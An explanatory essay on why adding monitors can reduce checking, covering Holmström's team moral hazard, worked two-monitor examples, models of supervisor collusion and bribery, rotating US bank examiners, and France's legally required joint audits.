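# Free-riding among multiple monitors: economic theory, joint audits and the testing of AI models

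## Why adding a second checker can reduce checking

A monitor is anyone whose job is to check another party's work or conduct, such as an auditor who examines a company's accounts, a bank that watches a borrower, a programmer who reviews a colleague's code, or an organisation that tests an AI model. Companies, lenders and governments often assign two or more monitors to the same task, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Whether this works depends on how hard each monitor searches when others are also checking. A monitor who expects another to find most of the problems has less reason to search. Economists call it free-riding when someone puts in less effort because others' effort yields much of the same benefit.

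Company audits are a simple example. An auditor, usually a single firm, gives investors an independent opinion on whether a company's accounts are sound. In a joint audit, two firms examine the same accounts and sign one report, so both have failed if they miss a fraud. Which firm looks harder, and do the two find more together than one would have found alone?

Whether a second audit firm reduces checking depends partly on what the two firms share. In a joint audit, as defined in the research review *Joint audit* (Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues, 2013), the firms coordinate their planning, share the work, review each other's share (the cross-review), and issue a single report for which they are jointly liable. In a double audit, each firm does all of the work and the company pays for everything twice. In a dual audit, the firms examine separate sets of financial information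 and give separate opinions, so neither relies on the other. In a joint audit, each firm does part of the work and takes the rest largely on trust, checking it only through the cross-review. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues list free-riding among the possible harms, where one auditor relies on the other's work and the evidence behind the report becomes less reliable.

The loss a monitor bears when a problem goes unnoticed matters as much as how the work is divided. This loss may come as damages, a fine, a lost client or a damaged reputation. A monitor's stake is the part of the total loss that it bears.

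### Holmström's theorem

Two auditors who sign one report are a small team. Outsiders may learn that the report was wrong, but they rarely learn which firm should have seen the error. When outsiders can observe only a team's joint result, and not each member's effort, the members have an incentive to shirk. Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), which gave it its name. He proved that a team that divides its whole output among its members cannot give all of them the right incentive, whatever formula it uses.

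The proof is short, and Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes, fills in its gaps. Member i chooses an effort aᵢ, which costs that member vᵢ(aᵢ). The efforts together produce an output worth x. The team as a whole does best when each member works up to the point where a little more effort would add exactly as much to output as it costs:

∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

Since nobody can observe effort, pay can depend only on output. Write sᵢ(x) for member i's share. A member who looks after his own interest weighs the cost of more effort against the rise in his share, and stops where

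sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

These two conditions agree only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, meaning that every member gains a full dollar from each extra dollar the team makes. But the shares add up to the output, so an extra dollar of output raises them by only one dollar in total, and two members would need two dollars. In an equal two-person partnership, each member keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar, so neither will do an hour's work that costs him 60 cents and would bring the team a dollar.

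Border labels this version a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth pay formulas. A contract might instead cut pay sharply as soon as output falls short. The full proof covers such contracts too. Suppose output falls short by a small amount ε. Nobody knows who slacked, so to deter everyone the contract must cut each member's pay by at least what that member would have saved by slacking. Near the efficient point this saving is about ε, because the last bit of effort there costs as much as it produces. With n members, total pay must therefore fall by about n times ε. But if the shares must always add up to the output, total pay can fall by only ε.

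The output of monitors is the loss they prevent. If two monitors split the loss from a missed problem, at least one bears less than the full loss and so has too little reason to look.

Holmström's solution is to drop the requirement that the members' shares add up to the team's whole output. Economists call this breaking the budget. In Border's version, each member receives a fixed bonus, larger than the cost of working properly, if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing if it falls short by any amount. A member who expects the others to do their part would lose the whole bonus by slacking even slightly, so slacking is not worthwhile. Someone outside the team has to hold the money that the members forfeit. Holmström thought this was one reason firms with outside owners may do better than partnerships that divide everything among the people who do the work. As Bryan (2016) puts it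 in *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*, shareholders are useful even if they supervise nobody, because they can take whatever the team does not receive.

### Where the repair breaks down

Eric Rasmusen, an economist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, observed in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (1987) that once output has fallen short, every team member would rather cancel the contract and share what there is than forfeit it. An outsider with a right to the forfeited money will block that. But the outsider then earns more when the team fails than when it succeeds, and could profit by paying one member to slack. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argued that this temptation explains why firms supervise their workers so much more often than they adopt Holmström's apparently cheaper scheme. Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral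 hazard in budget breaking*, replied with a payment plan for the outsider that removes the reason to cheat. This makes the scheme work in theory, but somebody must design and enforce the additional contract.

Rasmusen's own objection was to the theorem itself. Holmström assumed that members value money in proportion to its amount. If they instead dislike risk, a team can balance its budget and still get full effort by threatening them with a lottery. Under what Rasmusen called the scapegoat contract, the team responds to a shortfall by picking one member at random, fining him heavily and dividing the fine among the others. Under the "massacre" contract, all members but one pay, and the remaining member collects everything. The massacre contract is the stronger deterrent because it is the riskiest lottery available, and it works wherever any other balanced contract would. These threats work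 only if members have enough to lose or dislike risk strongly enough, and a monitor with a low cap on its liability has little to lose.

The theorem also leaves out luck. In Holmström's basic model, effort determines output exactly, so a shortfall proves that somebody slacked, but a careful auditor can still miss a well-hidden fraud. Bryan notes that the all-or-nothing penalty stops working under such uncertainty, because slightly less effort makes failure only slightly more likely, not certain. But penalizing each monitor for the whole loss whenever one occurs still gives each the right incentive on average, provided that they can bear the risk.

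A group penalty also requires somebody willing to impose it. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, modelled a manager who can withdraw support from anyone but does not want to punish people who were not at fault. If she declares a whole team responsible and the project fails, she cannot tell who should have stepped forward, so she punishes nobody. The members foresee this and do nothing. Naming one person responsible solves the problem in their model, but only if the manager cannot then punish the others. Holmström's model favours a group penalty instead because it assumes the authority will sanction a group that includes innocent members.

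Repeated collaboration can remedy free-riding without an outsider. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) cites the standard result that partners who expect to keep working together can sustain full effort through bonuses that each has an interest in honouring. This helps long-standing partners most, and it works only if some information about past effort eventually emerges.

### An illustration with one flaw and two monitors

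An invented example can separate the harmless part of free-riding from the harmful part. Suppose a piece of work contains one flaw, and missing it costs D. A monitor who finds the flaw with probability p spends D × p² on the search, so each further gain in p costs more than the one before. If two monitors search independently and find the flaw with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both miss it with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

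A single monitor who bears the whole loss minimises D(1 − p) + Dp². Setting the derivative to zero gives −D + 2Dp = 0, so p is 1/2 and the flaw gets through 50% of the time. If a second monitor joins and both keep p at 1/2, the flaw gets through only 25% of the time. Whoever appoints a second monitor probably expects that figure, but neither monitor would now choose 1/2.

Let each of them bear the full D. The first monitor minimises

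D(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + Dp₁²

and the derivative with respect to p₁ is zero when p₁ = (1 − p₂)/2. The more the partner searches, the less this monitor wants to. Economists describe such efforts as strategic substitutes. Against a partner who searches at 1/2, the best choice is 1/4; the partner, who now has a weaker colleague, then prefers 3/8; and the adjustments continue until both arrive at 1/3. The flaw gets past both with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%.

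A planner who wanted the lowest total cost would also choose 1/3. The planner minimises D(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + Dp₁² + Dp₂², and because the partner's search cost does not depend on p₁, the derivative with respect to p₁ is the same as in the monitor's own problem. The drop from 1/2 to 1/3 is therefore efficient, since getting the miss rate down to 25% would cost more in searching than it would save in losses. In evidence on real monitors, a firm that does less work after a second one joins may simply be avoiding duplication.

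If the two monitors instead split the loss equally, each bears half of D. The derivative is then zero when p₁ = (1 − p₂)/4, so in equilibrium both probabilities equal 1/5. The flaw gets through with probability 4/5 × 4/5, or 64%, which is higher than with one monitor alone.

| Arrangement | Each monitor's p | Flaw missed | Loss plus search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, full stake | 1/2 | 50% | 0.75 D |
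| Two monitors, both still at the lone monitor's effort | 1/2 | 25% | 0.75 D |
| Two monitors, full stake each | 1/3 | 44% | 0.67 D |
| Two monitors, half the stake each | 1/5 | 64% | 0.72 D |

Most of the harm comes from diluting the stake. A lone monitor with half the stake would search at 1/4 and miss the flaw 75% of the time, even with no partner to rely on. For a pair to miss no more than a single monitor that bears the whole loss, each must bear at least 83% of it, or 166% in total. To reach the planner's choice, each must bear all of it, or 200% in total. Holmström's theorem applies here again. Stakes that add up to the loss are too small, so somebody has to charge the monitors more than the loss in total.

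The last column shows that two monitors with half stakes have a lower total cost than one, 0.72 D against 0.75 D, even though they let more flaws through, because they spend so little on searching. This comparison assumes that D covers everybody's losses. If investors or the public suffer harm that no monitor pays for, the single monitor becomes the better choice once the true harm exceeds D by a little over a fifth.

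Larger groups follow the same pattern. In the illustration, adding a third monitor with a full stake lowers the miss rate from 44% to 39%, but if three monitors bear a third of the stake each, the miss rate is 67%. Even with full stakes, adding monitors does not always help. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) studied independent monitors who each suffer the whole penalty for a miss, and found that each becomes less vigilant as others join. The group improves only if the marginal cost of vigilance falls by more than 1% when a monitor's own chance of missing rises by 1%. If it falls by less, the monitors slacken so much that adding another makes a miss more likely. The illustration meets the condition for improvement.

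Cheng considered only outcomes in which all monitors behave alike. For a pair on the unfavourable side of the line, such an outcome is unstable. If one monitor searches slightly harder, the other cuts back by a larger proportion, and they drift towards one doing almost all the searching. A real pair in that position might therefore divide the work very unevenly, rather than both being lax.

### How the efforts combine

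In the illustration, either monitor can catch the flaw, so one monitor's work makes up for the other's idleness. Other kinds of checking combine effort differently. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, was written with computer security in mind and uses city walls to illustrate three possibilities. The defence may depend on the builders' total effort, on the lowest point of the wall (the weakest link) or, where there are several walls, on the highest one (the best shot).

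In the total-effort case, the system's reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort. Each agent gets a benefit v from a working system and bears a constant cost c for each unit of effort. Each wants the total to reach a certain level and supplies whatever the others don't, so when a colleague supplies one more unit, the agent supplies exactly one less. The agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost therefore supplies all the effort, and the rest supply none. Varian showed that this total is always less than the efficient amount. If the agents are identical, adding more of them leaves the total unchanged, even though the efficient total rises because more people benefit.

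Independent searching is related to this case. When each unit of search removes the same fraction of the remaining risk at the same cost, it fits Varian's formula, and the overall chance of a miss stays the same however many monitors join. This is also exactly the boundary case in Cheng's condition. In the illustration, by contrast, each extra unit of search costs a monitor more than the last, so both partners keep searching and avoid Varian's extreme outcome.

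Under weakest-link checking, checkers have no incentive to free-ride on each other. Suppose two auditors divide a company's subsidiaries and never look at each other's files, and a dishonest manager hides losses wherever scrutiny is weaker. Extra care by one firm cannot make up for carelessness by the other. Each firm therefore wants to match the other's effort up to its own limit, and the firm that values a sound audit least, relative to its costs, determines how much effort both make. The firms can settle at many levels of effort, including very low ones, because neither gains by being the only careful one. Varian found that identical agents who settle on the best of these levels do not underprovide effort, whatever the size of the group. When agents differ, each one added may be the weakest yet, so the system becomes less reliable as it grows.

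In best-shot checking, one good look is enough and the others add nothing. In Varian's model this gives the same outcome as total effort, with one agent doing the work. When nobody has assigned the job, it is unclear who that agent will be. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Any one member of a group can secure a benefit for all by making a sacrifice, but everyone loses if each leaves it to the others.

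The members could agree that one of them will act. Without an agreement, and if all of them reason alike, each acts with some probability. A volunteer gets the benefit b minus the cost c for certain. A member who waits gets b unless all the others wait too. If each waits with probability q, a member of a group of n is indifferent between the two when

qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b

When acting costs one quarter of the benefit, a member on his own would always act. With two members, each waits with probability 1/4, and nobody acts in 6% of cases. That failure rate rises to 12.5% with three members and about 18% with five, and it approaches 25% in very large groups. Diekmann found that being in a group does not make members better off on average either, because each can expect no more than he would get by volunteering every time.

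Laboratory evidence only partly supports the worry. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had subjects play the game once, in groups of between 3 and about 100. Individual willingness to volunteer did not fall steadily with group size, and a higher cost discouraged people only in the smallest groups. Neither result fits the calculation above. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, offer one reason. They gave all but one member of each group $10 and let any of the others give up a small sum so that the person left out would receive something too. Between 15% and 36% of subjects volunteered at the first possible instant, which makes sense only for people who want to be the one who helps. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the experimenters named the donor to the room, and lowest when it cost $4 and donors stayed anonymous. A minority of that size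 is enough when only one volunteer is needed. It is unclear how far this applies to audit firms or banks, which weigh fees against hours.

Sharing costs can also make a larger group more likely to get the job done. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), this can happen when the cost to each volunteer falls steeply as more people volunteer and is low enough to begin with.

### Stake, visibility, overlap and equality

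Which of these cases a real arrangement falls into depends most clearly on the size of each monitor's stake. A second monitor does the most harm when it only divides a loss that one monitor used to bear in full. Liability law partly determines each stake by deciding whether a victim can collect the whole loss from either auditor or only a share from each. Reputation also affects the stake, but reputational losses are not necessarily divided the way damages are. If a scandal ruins both auditors equally, each may have close to a full stake, whatever the courts would award.

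An authority that sees what each monitor did can reward or punish it individually, and Holmström's problem disappears. But partners who see each other's effort may behave worse. Varian showed that total effort is never higher when agents move one after another than when they move together, and may be lower, because the first agent can do little and leave the rest to the second. In the illustration with full stakes, a monitor who moves first and cannot return to the task later does best by not searching. The second then searches at 1/2, and the pair misses the flaw 50% of the time instead of 44%. For such cases, Varian advises letting the party with the weaker incentive go first, so that the one with more at stake knows it must finish the job.

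Overlap between the monitors' tasks creates both the opportunity to free-ride and the protection a second monitor can provide. If the two monitors in the illustration each search a separate half of the work, at half the cost, neither can rely on the other. Provided that each bears the full loss from a flaw in its own half, they search at 1/2 and miss the flaw 50% of the time, so the second monitor only makes it clear who missed it. If they instead split any loss equally, regardless of whose half contained the flaw, both drop to 1/4 and the miss rate rises to 75%. A joint audit combines divided fieldwork with an overlapping cross-review, and how much protection it gives depends on how seriously the firms take the review.

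Partners are seldom equal. A large audit firm may have specialists and foreign offices that a small one lacks, so the same search costs it less. Models of two unequal auditors cover this difference in detail. If the second monitor in the illustration has a full stake but twice the search cost, then in equilibrium it has a 1/7 chance of finding the flaw and the first has a 3/7 chance. Together they miss the flaw 49% of the time, compared with 50% for the stronger monitor working alone.

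## Several supervisors as a safeguard against collusion

Real monitors sometimes find a problem and take a bribe to hide it. Holmström's and Varian's models leave this out, although their monitors may be lazy. An audit firm afraid of losing a client, or a bank examiner hoping for a job at the bank, faces a milder form of the same temptation. The risk of such collusion is the strongest theoretical reason for appointing more than one monitor, since a company may be unable to afford to bribe two.

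### The price of an honest report

Jean Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argued that coalitions between people at different levels of an organisation may considerably reduce supervisory effort. The standard model of the problem has three levels. A principal, such as a company's shareholders or a government, wants a job done but cannot watch over it. An agent does the job and knows something the principal doesn't, such as how cheaply it can be done. A supervisor can discover this and is supposed to report it, but may secretly accept a bribe from the agent to report nothing.

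Suppose that a manager can do the job for 100 less than the principal believes. If nobody tells the principal, the manager keeps the 100, so he would pay up to 100 for silence. Write π for this hidden gain and R for the supervisor's reward for reporting it. The supervisor's report is bribe-proof only if

R ≥ π

The reward must be at least what the manager would pay for silence. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, call this a "bounty-hunter" scheme. The principal gains nothing from it, because the 100 he recovers from the manager goes to the supervisor. He also has to pay supervisors who would have been honest anyway, because he cannot tell which ones they are. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, also from 1996, Kofman and Lawarrée weighed that expense against the harm from letting dishonest auditors take bribes, and found that tolerating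 some bribery can be cheaper. Adding a second supervisor is worthwhile if it lowers the reward needed to keep supervisors honest.

### Dividing what the regulators know

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that a government can lower the cost of preventing collusion by splitting regulatory tasks, and the information that goes with them, among several regulators.

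In an invented example, a company's hidden profit depends on its fuel costs and its wage costs. It keeps 100 if the government learns neither, 30 if the government learns one, and nothing if it learns both. A single regulator who has discovered both can sell his silence for 100, so the government must pay him 100 for an honest report.

Now suppose one regulator examines fuel and another examines wages, and neither knows what the other has found. If the wage regulator has found nothing, the company would pay 70 to keep its fuel costs secret, because a report would cut its profit from 100 to 30. If the wage regulator is about to report the wage costs, keeping the fuel costs secret is worth only 30 to the company. A regulator who wants to be sure the company accepts his offer can therefore ask for no more than 30. The government can match that by offering each regulator 30, or 60 in total.

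The saving depends on the regulators' caution. Laffont and Martimort found that their result holds when the timing of the game or the agent's preferences change, as long as regulators make only "safe" offers, which the agent accepts whatever its private circumstances. In the example, a bolder regulator could ask the company for 70. If it refused, he could still report the fuel costs and collect his 30, so he would lose nothing by asking. To stop him, the government would have to offer each regulator 70. Two honest reports would then cost 140, more than one regulator's report on both facts.

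Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, point out that the 1999 model also assumes that the regulators have access to different information and that each one's probability of discovering something is fixed in advance. Neither regulator decides how hard to look, so free-riding cannot arise in the model.

Even a lone supervisor is easier to keep honest if he does not know everything. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, studied a supervisor who receives only a clue about the agent's costs. Because he is unsure what the agent can afford, his secret deals sometimes fail, which benefits the principal. A supervisor is useless to the principal if he knows nothing about the costs, or if he knows them exactly and can arrange a perfect deal, so the most valuable supervisor has partial knowledge.

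Separating monitors can also help prevent collusion when both look for the same thing. In Hiriart and colleagues' own model, one monitor may inspect a risky firm before any accident and another may investigate afterwards. A single agency doing both jobs could spread its bribes over both occasions, which makes them easier to hide than one large payment. With separate agencies, the later investigator may expose both the firm's carelessness and the earlier bribe. Preventing bribery becomes cheaper, so the government orders more inspections of both kinds. The two kinds of monitoring therefore reinforce each other, whereas the efforts in the earlier illustration were strategic substitutes. In this model, however, the government chooses how often to inspect, and the monitors do not choose how hard to work.

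Canada made a change of this kind in aviation. Its Department of Transport once ran much of the industry while also setting safety standards, licensing carriers and investigating accidents. After concern grew about the department's independence, the government gave accident investigation to a new Canadian Aviation Safety Board.

More officials can also mean more bribes. In a 1993 model by Shleifer and Vishny, each official sets his own bribe without regard to the others, and the firm pays too much in total. Hiriart and colleagues accept that this may describe countries with weak institutions, but object that the model leaves out what a government could do in response.

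### An occasional honest check

A second monitor does not have to examine everything. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, considered shareholders who can use two kinds of auditor. Internal auditors cost nothing but will collude with the manager, while external auditors are expensive and never collude. The best contract may have the shareholders send in the external auditor at random.

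Suppose again that the manager has 100 to hide, that an external audit costs 30, and that an internal auditor caught filing a false clean report faces a penalty of 400. If the shareholders send the external auditor after one clean report in five, the internal auditor expects to lose 80 by lying and will not accept a smaller bribe. The manager will pay at most 80, because he has a one-in-five chance of losing the 100 despite the bribe. If the shareholders check slightly more often than this, the two cannot agree on a bribe. The external audits then cost the shareholders little more than 6 per clean report, compared with 30 if they checked every one, or the 100 they would have to pay a bounty hunter.

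Punishing the manager more harshly can make bribery harder to prevent, because he will then pay more to avoid being reported. If the shareholders add a fine of 100 when his secret comes out, they must check one in three clean reports to prevent the bribe, instead of one in five.

The shareholders must also carry out the checks they have announced. If the threat works, every clean report is true and the external audit looks like a waste of money. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) studied principals who cannot commit to auditing. They found that an auditor whose independence is easily compromised can then be useless, even when the sanctions for fraud are severe. They concluded that this creates a demand for independent external auditors.

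### When both supervisors can be bought

Because an honest outsider may not be available, the prisoner's dilemma paper examined whether two corruptible supervisors could police each other. The principal sends both at once and compares their reports. If the reports disagree, the principal rewards the supervisor who told the truth, who has evidence to prove it, and penalizes the other. If the reports agree, both supervisors receive only the normal wage.

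A manager with 100 to hide can offer each supervisor at most 50. If the reward and the penalty are both 60, a supervisor's gain or loss is as follows.

| This supervisor's choice | The other tells the truth | The other lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0 | 60 |
| Lie for a bribe of 50 | −10 | 50 |

Each supervisor is better off telling the truth, whatever the other does, and when both do, the principal pays no reward. The penalty only has to be slightly larger than the bribe.

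Kofman and Lawarrée attributed the fact that such a powerful scheme is not more common to the cost of doubling the supervision. They also noted that the supervisors must not communicate, and that collusion becomes more likely if the game is repeated. Both supervisors would be better off if both lied, so those who work together year after year have a reason to agree to lie. Joint auditors plan their work together and review each other's files, so the scheme suits them poorly.

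The principal could save money by sending the second corruptible supervisor only some of the time, but this is a much weaker safeguard than an occasional honest check. Suppose the principal sends a second supervisor after half of all clean reports, offers 90 for exposing a lie, and tells neither supervisor whether he is first or second. If each expects the other to take a bribe, only the second can earn the reward by refusing. Each supervisor puts his chance of being second at one in three, so any bribe above 30 tempts him, and the manager can afford more than 60. A larger penalty makes no difference, because nobody is caught when everybody takes the bribe. Telling the second supervisor his position every time also fails. He demands 90, but the first supervisor knows that his successor can be bought and will settle for almost nothing.

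The principal can solve this by telling the second supervisor his position only some of the time, without letting the manager know whether he has been told. If the principal tells him half the time, a reward of 90 and a penalty of 220 are enough to prevent the bribes. A supervisor who knows he is second also knows that the first one lied, and demands more than the manager can profitably offer, so the first supervisor runs a real risk of exposure. Kofman and Lawarrée describe the failure of the simpler schemes as a knife-edge result, since a reward larger than the manager's whole gain would also work.

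### When looking takes work

These two-supervisor schemes assume that supervisors learn the truth without effort. If supervisors must search for it, the incentives that prevented bribery may be too weak to make them search.

In the table's example, suppose that one manager in ten has something to hide and that looking costs a supervisor 10. A supervisor who files a clean report without looking has a 10% chance of being contradicted if his partner looks. His expected penalty is 6, less than the cost of looking. If his partner doesn't look, the expected reward for looking is also 6, so looking still isn't worthwhile. Neither looks, their clean reports agree, and the principal sees nothing wrong. A penalty above 100 would make it worthwhile to look if the partner is looking, but two supervisors who don't look would still never contradict each other. The reward would have to exceed the 100 that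 the manager hides to make looking worthwhile when the partner doesn't look.

A second monitor can deter bribery because he may expose a false report, but he can also reduce effort by letting the first monitor free-ride. A large enough reward can sometimes prevent both bribery and shirking. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) let the agent pay the supervisor in advance not to monitor. They found that the principal can ignore both this kind of collusion and the supervisor's temptation to shirk if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Presumably, a reward large enough to deter bribery then also covers the cost of monitoring.

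*Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011) models two regulators overseeing the same firm. When the regulators fail to coordinate, they monitor the firm more in total than they would if they coordinated, although they set it easier cost targets.

Separate reports also reduce the problem described by Holmström's theorem, because a contradiction between them shows which monitor fell short. A double audit could provide that comparison, but a joint audit provides much less of it because it produces a single report.

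### American banks with alternating supervisors

The United States has two sets of bank supervisors with different loyalties. State agencies charter many of the country's banks and supervise them together with a federal body, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Riegle Act of 1994 led the two sides to take turns examining many of these banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how the two sides rated the same bank between 1996 and 2010. Because the turns followed a fixed schedule, tougher ratings from one side could not be explained simply by that side examining banks when they were in worse condition.

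Examiners rate a bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble). Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and 69% of those that took a bank to 3 or worse, but 45% of the upgrades. A switch from state to federal examiners worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the usual variation in that bank's ratings over time. The gap between state and federal ratings was widest for the quality of management, where examiners have the most discretion. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination took part in the rotation between state and federal examiners, and most were small.

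Banks responded to the tougher examiners. In federal periods they held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived.

State leniency was associated with later trouble. When the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger than usual, with federal examiners the harsher, the bank was 40% more likely to become a "problem bank". That label means a rating of 4 or 5, so the measure of trouble comes from the same supervisors. States with wider gaps also had more bank failures, but a weak local economy could cause both. The 2013 draft said that inconsistent supervision harms the effectiveness of regulation, while the abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators*, the version published in 2014, says that it "may" do so. Two of the four authors worked at Federal Reserve banks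 when they circulated an early draft. The state supervisors' association sent them comments on that draft (CSBS, 2012).

The start of the rotation comes closest to a test of changing the number of monitors. Before it, banks faced federal and state supervision at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues followed them for eight quarters before and after the change and compared them with similar national banks and thrifts, whose supervision stayed the same. Ratings became more lenient once the supervisors took turns. This suggests that a strict monitor is less effective when a lenient one replaces it half the time. The result does not measure free-riding, because the federal examiners came less often and the study did not record how hard either side worked during an examination. Agarwal and colleagues also could not rule out that the federal examiners marked banks down in anticipation of the states'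 leniency.

Bribery does not seem to explain the gap. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues suggested in a 2012 draft that capture by the industry could account for some of the differences between states, but in the 2013 version they found no support for corruption. State leniency did not vary with measures such as convictions of officials, and states whose examiners more often moved into private finance were stricter. These measures are indirect, and the data do not record bribes or favours. The local economy had the strongest influence. A one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment widened the gap between federal and state ratings by about half, perhaps because state supervisors wanted to protect local jobs and lending. States that spent more of their budgets on training examiners were also less lenient. Poorly trained examiners may search less thoroughly or fail to understand what they find, and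 their ratings would look the same in either case.

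## France: two auditors required by law

French joint auditors work at the same time, unlike the American bank examiners who take turns. According to H3C's *Joint Audit in France* (2022), France is the largest economy that requires joint audits for all listed companies with consolidated accounts, which combine the accounts of a parent company and its subsidiaries. H3C was the French audit regulator until the end of 2023, when the Haute autorité de l'audit (H2A) took over its work.

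### Which companies need two auditors

Writers give different dates for the French rule because its scope has changed. Revue Banque traces it to a law of 24 July 1867, when company auditors were not professionals. The modern rule began with the company law of 24 July 1966, which, according to H3C's *Le co-commissariat aux comptes* (2022), required two auditors at companies that raised money from the public. Studies therefore say that listed companies have needed two since 1966. Some writers give 1984, when the rule was extended to companies with consolidated accounts. Extensions in 1984 and 2003 also brought in banks, other financial firms and political parties.

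French law now requires two auditors for companies that must publish consolidated accounts, and for banks, finance companies and investment firms above certain sizes, according to H2A's *Suivi du marché du contrôle légal des comptes* (2025). A stock exchange listing alone does not trigger the requirement, so a listed company without subsidiaries may have a single auditor.

The rule covers few French companies but most of the large ones. Of the 200,469 entities with a statutory audit in 2024, 5.3% had joint auditors. The share was about 57% among the 1,342 "public-interest entities", a European legal category covering mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. H2A counted 710 audit appointments at the 374 listed companies outside banking and insurance, so about 90% of these companies had two auditors if none had three. The same calculation gives roughly 86% for banks and 30% for insurers.

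France has kept the requirement through two changes to its audit law. The PACTE law of 2019 raised the size above which a company must have an auditor, and the number of audited entities fell by 17% between 2021 and 2024. Joint appointments rose slightly over the same period, from 20,684 to 21,188. *Ordonnance n° 2023-1142 du 6 décembre 2023* (2023) renumbered the Commercial Code's articles on auditors. H2A's *Vademecum Commission des sanctions* (2026), a digest of disciplinary rulings up to June 2026, still sets out the joint auditors' duties to divide the work evenly and review each other's work. The latest ruling on cross-review in the digest dates from February 2026, though such rulings concern audits from earlier years.

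### From appointment to signature

The two auditors must now come from separate firms. In the late 1980s the stock market regulator accepted two from the same firm, according to a Revue Banque article that questions the value of requiring two auditors. Partners in one firm share profits, clients and a reputation, so they are close to being a single monitor. In 1993 a question to the government in the Assemblée nationale cited press reports that some large audit firms were preparing to get round the rules. The profession's code of ethics now forbids joint auditors to have managers, financial ties or a network in common. In 2023 the disciplinary panel ruled that an indirect link through a shared shareholder also breaks this rule, whether or not it affected anyone's judgment.

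Before accepting an appointment, each firm checks on its own that it has the skills and staff for the job. The two firms then agree with the company on how to divide the work and fees, and record the division in the engagement letter. An appointment normally lasts six financial years. The two terms usually end in different years, so that a new auditor joins one who already knows the company.

Joint auditors are also allowed to serve longer than a single auditor. *Point sur la nomination d'un commissaire aux comptes* (2021), a note by the accounting firm Eurex, gives the maximum as 24 years for joint auditors and 10 for a single auditor, or 16 if the company holds a tender after the first ten. H3C argues that long terms protect auditors from dismissal when they challenge a client. In theory, working together for a long time can discourage joint auditors from shirking, but it can also make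 collusion easier.

Each firm first studies the company separately, assessing where errors or fraud are likely and how large an error would have to be to mislead a reader of the accounts. This stage resembles a double audit. The firms then compare their assessments, agree on the tests to carry out and divide most of the testing between them.

NEP 100, the professional standard on joint audits, requires a balanced division of the work. Under a 2012 opinion by H3C, the division is presumed balanced if the hours and fees are split no more unevenly than 60/40, and unbalanced if the split goes beyond 70/30. Other facts, such as each team's experience, can overturn either presumption. H3C's *Foire aux questions sur l'exercice du co-commissariat aux comptes* (2022) names only one split, 90/10, as unbalanced whatever the circumstances. It also rules out one firm doing most of the audit while the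 other only reviews it, and a firm may not cite lack of skill as a reason for taking the smaller part.

These limits apply to each company separately, and important subsidiaries do not always need two auditors. Two firms could therefore split the parent company's audit evenly while one of them earned far more from the group as a whole. That firm would have more to lose if the group changed auditors.

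The firms must also exchange tasks during their term, although the standard sets no interval. H3C considers this essential, because without it the arrangement would be a fixed division of labour plus a review. The exchange also gives each firm a reason to be careful. If a firm skimps on checking the valuation of stock this year, its partner may take over that area next year and find what it missed.

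In the cross-review, each firm examines whether the other carried out the agreed tests, gathered enough evidence and drew sensible conclusions from it. A reviewer who is not convinced must do additional work. Regular conversations and joint meetings with management are not enough, even between colleagues who know and trust each other. The reviewer does not have to repeat the tests, and H3C declined to set a minimum amount of work. It said only that the time spent should in principle match the nature and volume of the work under review.

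The two firms then sign a single report. If they disagree, the report must give both opinions, so neither has to endorse the other's view. In this respect, a French joint audit keeps some of the protection of separate reports.

French law also makes each firm's effort more visible than Holmström's model assumes. Each auditor must keep its own file showing what it tested, what it reviewed and why it was satisfied. Inspectors can later check the file, and the disciplinary panel judges each auditor's faults separately. If both auditors were at fault, a victim may claim the whole loss from either one, so adding a second firm does not necessarily halve what the first stands to lose. In principle, France has addressed both main causes of free-riding, provided that inspectors check often enough and the files accurately reflect the work.

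### What inspectors and disciplinary panels have found

H2A's *Synthèse du programme de contrôle 2024* says that inspectors visit every auditor at least once every six years, or every three years for those who audit large public-interest entities. In 2024 they inspected 53 firms with public-interest clients and 700 without. They choose a sample of audits according to risk, so they will never examine most files from any given year.

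H3C acknowledged that "in some cases" the split had been so uneven that it defeated the purpose of the law. It also acknowledged that its inspections had produced findings about cross-reviews, but argued that these did not count against joint auditing because inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, which are often joint. The point about selection is fair, but H3C gave no figure for how often either problem occurred.

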